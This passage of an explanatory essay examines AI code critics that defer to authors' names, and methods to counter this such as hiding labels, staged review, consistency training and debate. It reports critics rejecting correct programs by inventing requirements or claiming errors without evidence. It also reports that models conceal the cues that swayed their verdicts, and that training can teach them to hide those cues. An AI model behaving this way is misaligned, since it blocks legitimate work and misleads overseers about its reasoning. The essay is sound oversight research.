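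Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48% of cases, the model claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the model invented a requirement. Explanations could be misleading even when the verdict was right. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy program, it described the symptom at least 94% of the time but identified the type of bug only 58% to 71% of the time.

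An overly strict critic can look independent in a label-swap test. With the longest prompt, Llama rejected 98% of the buggy programs in the largest set. If a senior's name raised its threshold for rejection by half a standard deviation, it would still reject 94%, so its measured deference would be only 0.04. But Llama also rejected 88% of the correct programs, so this independence would be of little use to an overseer.

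The models judged short programs they could not run, and half of the programs were buggy, so the error rates may not apply to a current reviewer in a real codebase. The effect of the prompt is a more general warning that a developer who demands more criticism to make a critic bolder may get more false alarms without any gain in sensitivity.

### From CriticGPT to deployed code review

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had already found this trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, which they trained mostly on programs in which contractors had planted subtle bugs. They asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints.

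To control the balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques or partial critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of:

score + modifier × number of passages criticised

The score came from a model trained to predict human ratings. A higher modifier favoured longer critiques, which caught more real problems but also contained more spurious ones. The researchers could therefore adjust this balance without retraining CriticGPT, but they did not know which setting would help people most.

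Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so the pairing was better at removing false alarms than at finding bugs the critic had missed. If CriticGPT had withheld a criticism, the contractors would probably not have added it.

OpenAI's later, deployed code reviewer favours fewer false alarms over more catches. Trębacz and colleagues want it to show a finding only if the following is positive:

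P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In the example of 1,000 items, each extra flaw took more than four hours of checking to catch. Even if false alarms do no other harm, showing the stricter critic's extra flags is worthwhile only if catching each flaw saves more work than that. This would easily be true of a security hole in a live service, but probably not of a misaligned button.

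Trębacz and colleagues instead accept more false alarms from automated checks when training code-writing models, because no engineer has to read them and the checker catches more mistakes. They warn against using the same checker to flag mistakes to engineers. The right threshold for a critic therefore depends on who has to deal with its flags.

When GPT-5 had access to the whole codebase and could run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Better tools can therefore reduce joint misses without the extra false alarms that a lower threshold brings, though they don't remove deference.

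### Hiding names

The most direct way to remove a label's effect is to delete the label before the critic sees the work. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that authorship labels in filenames changed the scores models gave to identical texts, and it suggests scrambling such metadata. But watermarks, favourite phrases and rhythm can still reveal the author, and they are much harder to remove than a filename. GPT-4o-mini could recognise some authors by their text alone.

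When the work under review is code, access to the whole codebase helps a critic find bugs but may also let it look up who wrote each line in the version history. To hide the author, a developer would have to remove names from the history as well as from the file under review.

Some evidence suggests that the displayed label matters more than recognisable style. Chae and colleagues put 90 research proposals into a uniform format and had ten models rate them. Telling a model that a proposal was its own or another model's shifted the scores, but the actual author made no significant difference. However, the uniform format may have removed most of the stylistic clues to authorship, and the labels gave no information about seniority. Chae and colleagues leave open whether withholding labels reliably removes the bias.

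A critic may also judge anonymous work more harshly. The judges in *Same Text, Different Filename* often gave lower scores to a text with an uninformative label than to the same text labelled as written by a person or a language model. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports a similar ranking, in which models favoured work from experts, then from people in general, then from language models, and put work of unknown origin last. If a critic behaves this way, hiding names would reduce deference partly by making the critic stricter with everyone, which would bring back the problem of false alarms. A developer should measure false alarms again after removing names.

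### Revealing context in stages

Forensic scientists sometimes need information that could also bias them. A fingerprint examiner has to compare a smudged print from a crime scene with a suspect's clear one, but seeing the clear print can change what the examiner sees in the smudged one. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror et al., 2015) proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyses the crime-scene print and records the findings, with their confidence in each, before seeing the suspect's print.

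The examiner may revise the first analysis afterwards, within limits. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or allow additions but no deletions. If the examiner wants to change a judgement they had been sure of, the laboratory could forbid the change or ask a second examiner for a blind review. Dror and colleagues think that documenting changes isn't enough, because it makes bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because an official inquiry had found circular reasoning behind its mistaken identification of a man named Mayfield.

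A company could apply the same idea to an AI critic:

1. The critic reads the code without the author's name, the author's description or the overseer's opinion. It records what the code does, any suspected flaws and its confidence in each.
2. The critic then sees the requirements and the author's description, and checks them against its record.
3. It sees the author's name last, and only if the review requires it. It may add findings or comment on earlier ones, but it can't delete any.

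This order might have helped with the Selenium change that every model approved, in which the code didn't match the author's description. A critic that had already written down what the condition did could have compared that with the description and reported the contradiction.

The company can also use the record to check for deference continuously. If a critic often loses confidence in its findings after it sees a senior's name, but rarely after a junior's, the company has found deference in real work without a separate experiment. The procedure requires an extra pass over the code and raises some false alarms that the context would have resolved. If a description explains that an odd behaviour is intentional, for instance, the critic can say so next to the original finding instead of removing it.

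Overseers could also write down their own impression before they open the critic's report. This would reduce anchoring and make an information cascade less likely. But it would use up much of the time the critic is supposed to save, so a company might require it only for its riskiest changes.

### Training a critic to ignore labels

A developer can train the critic to give the same verdict whatever the label is, instead of hiding the label. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) describe a simple version in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They record a model's answer to a plain question, add a misleading cue to the question, and train the model to give the recorded answer anyway. For a critic, the recorded answer would be its review of unlabelled code, and the cue would be the chief architect's name.

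In one sycophancy experiment, the user expressed a preference for a wrong answer, as in "I like answer A, but what do you think?" Training made the models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, less likely to follow the user, without making them less accurate on ordinary questions. Training on a model's own answers generally worked better than training on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experiment is direct evidence about deference to an overseer, but only suggestive about deference to a producer.

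This training can't make a critic better than it is without the label. If the critic overlooks a flaw in anonymous code, it learns to overlook the flaw in the architect's code too. Identical verdicts are also a poor goal on their own, since a critic that approves everything achieves them. The training therefore also needs items with planted flaws and items known to be sound. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) takes a related approach, training judges on controlled variations to separate quality from irrelevant cues.

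Consistency training can also hide the bias it fails to remove. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, point out that the recorded answer never mentions the cue, because it was produced without the cue. A model trained to reproduce that answer may therefore learn to stop mentioning the cue while still following it. After training, both models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, mentioned the cue less often on questions where it had changed the answer.

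Their alternative rewards only the verdict and leaves the rest of the response free. The model answers each question many times with and without the cue, and the reward for each answer with the cue is:

reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

Here p is how often the model shows the behaviour when the cue is present, and p_ref is the same rate without the cue. T is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a critic flags a flaw in 80% of attempts when the code is anonymous and in 60% when it carries a senior's name. Under the senior's name, a review that flags the flaw gets a reward of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and one that doesn't gets 0.2 × (−0.6) = −0.12. Training raises the 60% rate until it matches the anonymous rate, at which point the reward is zero.

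Imran and colleagues trained the models on one type of misleading cue and tested them on five others. For Llama, both methods reduced the influence of the other five cues by similar amounts. For GPT OSS, only the new method reduced their influence on average. The new method also largely preserved how often the models mentioned a cue, although GPT OSS mentioned the cue used in training less often. The new method worked with 64 questions, whereas the older one needed at least 2,000. However, the new method required 128 answers to each version of every question.

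A critic that writes "the author is an expert, so this is probably intended" is safer for an overseer than one that thinks the same without saying so. Critics may seldom give this warning, even before any training. *The Judge Who Never Admits* found that models' explanations almost never mentioned the source labels that had shifted their verdicts. Developers therefore can't rely on a critic's explanations to confirm that it ignores names, and have to swap the labels and compare the verdicts.

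### Steering internal representations

A developer can also try to change the model's internal activity while it works. Mammen and colleagues had models process correct answers written in the style of an expert or a beginner, with no names or titles. The average difference in internal activity between the two styles gave a direction that roughly represents expertise. Subtracting this direction while the models answered medical questions made them less likely to follow a physician who endorsed a wrong answer, and accuracy recovered towards its normal level. Adding it made low-ranking sources more persuasive.

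The result suggests that models respond to expert style and expert titles through some of the same internal features. If so, deleting a senior engineer's name may not be enough to prevent deference when the code comments still sound like an expert's. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) studies a case closer to the review of AI-written work. It compares judges' internal activity on texts that begin with "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" and tests interventions on this activity.

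Steering needs no retraining, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a critic from another developer usually lacks. Mammen and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, so it isn't clear that the method would work for a large model that reviews code. Steering might also weaken a critic's ability to recognise expert work, which it needs to judge that work well, so a developer should check that the critic can still do this after steering.

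### Evidence that an engineer can run

If a critic reports its evidence and leaves the overseer to weigh the producer's track record, a good reputation is less likely to be counted twice. But a critic's explanation is not always evidence, as the vague complaints about correct programs show. A test that makes the program fail is much stronger evidence than an explanation alone.

Jin and Chen used this idea to reduce false alarms. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions. If the original passed the tests and the fix changed nothing or made things worse, they overturned the rejection. If the original failed and the fix passed, they kept the rejection. On the largest set of tasks, this reduced the average share of correct programs rejected from 69% to 29%. The share of buggy programs accepted rose slightly, by less than half a percentage point for most models.

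The filter used unusually good tests, both the benchmark's own and extra ones written by GPT-4o. A company with tests this thorough could run them on the original program. It would be more realistic to have the critic write a failing test for each flaw it reports. This would remove many vague complaints, but it would also suppress correct criticisms that are difficult to test, such as that the code will be hard to maintain. The critic could report those separately as unverified.

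### Several critics

Using critics from several model families could cancel out some of their preferences, because models don't all favour the same names. For this reason, *Same Text, Different Filename* recommends averaging over several models and repeated attempts. But averaging can't remove a preference that all the models share, and most models tested so far give more credit to experts.

Extra critics also add false alarms. Suppose a company runs three copies of the original critic from the 1,000-item example and investigates anything at least one flags. If the copies made independent errors, they would find 17.5 of the 20 flaws and raise about 140 false alarms. That is only slightly better than the stricter critic, which found 16 flaws with 147 false alarms. Real critics' errors overlap, so the company would find fewer flaws. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found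 that, for the same reason, a majority vote among copies of one judge helps less than expected.

### Debate that allows for human error

Most of these methods change the critic. In 2025, AI safety researchers proposed looking instead for conclusions that don't depend on people being right every time.

In their version of debate, one AI system, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. The argument breaks down into small questions for people to answer. The researchers assume that people answer at most a small share, ε, of these questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore replace any of the human answers, up to that share. If both debaters had unlimited ability, Alice could win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size.

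Suppose there are 1,000 questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace ten answers. If Alice's case depends on one engineer's judgement that a module is sound, Bob replaces that answer and wins. If 25 separate judgements support the case and any 15 would be enough, Bob can't defeat it. An argument that relies on trust in a single respected source would therefore fail, even if nobody had noticed the deference.

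Deciding which questions the limit applies to is difficult. An overseer who detects 50% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound items is wrong on 59 of 1,000 ordinary items, or 5.9%, but on half of the flawed items. If the debaters steer people towards flawed work from trusted producers, a limit of 6% would be far too low.

ε is also hard to measure when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion is to compare people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time, though such teams may defer to the same sources. Another is to raise ε until the debate stops producing useful results, then lower it a little. This would base the limit on what is practical rather than on how often people err. The proposal is still theoretical, so it offers developers a way to think about human error more than a remedy they can use now.

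### An acceptance test

A company can test whether a critic is good enough by measuring three things on the same set of work. The set should include planted flaws, real flaws that were found only after approval, and many items without flaws.

- **Deference:** The critic and a group of experts review the same items under swapped labels, including the most authoritative names the critic will meet in practice.
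- **Missed flaws caught:** Overseers first review the items alone, at their normal speed and with the normal labels. The company then counts how many of the flaws they missed the critic finds.
- **False alarms within a fixed budget:** The company sets the time available for checking flags and counts the real flaws and false alarms that engineers come across in that time.

The deference measure has to allow for chance, because a critic can change its verdict even when the label stays the same. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) does this by counting only changes beyond those expected by chance. In its test of authority cues, language-model judges changed 9 to 32 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain. Across all twelve bias tests, the figure for the median 2026 judge was 9.7, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a newer critic is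 free of the problem, and should repeat the test after each update. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that irrelevant cues changed models' verdicts on identical code, and it recommends reporting sensitivity to bias alongside accuracy.

A critic can pass the first part of the test and fail the second. Suppose experts and two critics review 100 flawed items under each label, and the experts also serve as the overseers. The experts miss 50 of the flaws when the items carry the senior's name.

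| | Experts | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught, junior's name | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| Flaws caught, senior's name | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Caught, of the 50 the overseers missed | – | 7 | 25 |
| Flaws that escape both | – | 43 | 25 |

A company that tested only deference would choose Critic A, which defers less than the experts and so, on these figures, meets both the human-parity standard and the stricter one. But Critic A mostly finds flaws that the overseers would have caught anyway, and 43 of the 100 flaws in seniors' work would still get through. Critic B fails both standards, but only 25 flaws would get through with it, provided the overseers stay as careful as before and act on its correct flags.

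The second measure also needs less data. With 50 missed flaws, the 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 26% for Critic A and 37% to 63% for Critic B, so the company can be confident that B is better at catching flaws its overseers miss. The company could not establish from the same experiment that the two critics differ in deference.

McAleese and colleagues ran an early version of this measure on ChatGPT training examples that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the example again with its critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" examples without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only examples in which it had reported a problem,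 and its critiques could have swayed the people reviewing them.

The fixed budget prevents a critic from passing just by flagging more. Suppose engineers have time to check 60 flags per 1,000 items. The original critic in the first example raises 59 flags, so the engineers can check them all and find 10 flaws. The stricter critic raises 163. If the engineers pick 60 of those at random, they will find only about 6 flaws, even though the critic detected 16. If the critic ranks its flags by the strength of the evidence, the top 60 should contain about 12 flaws.
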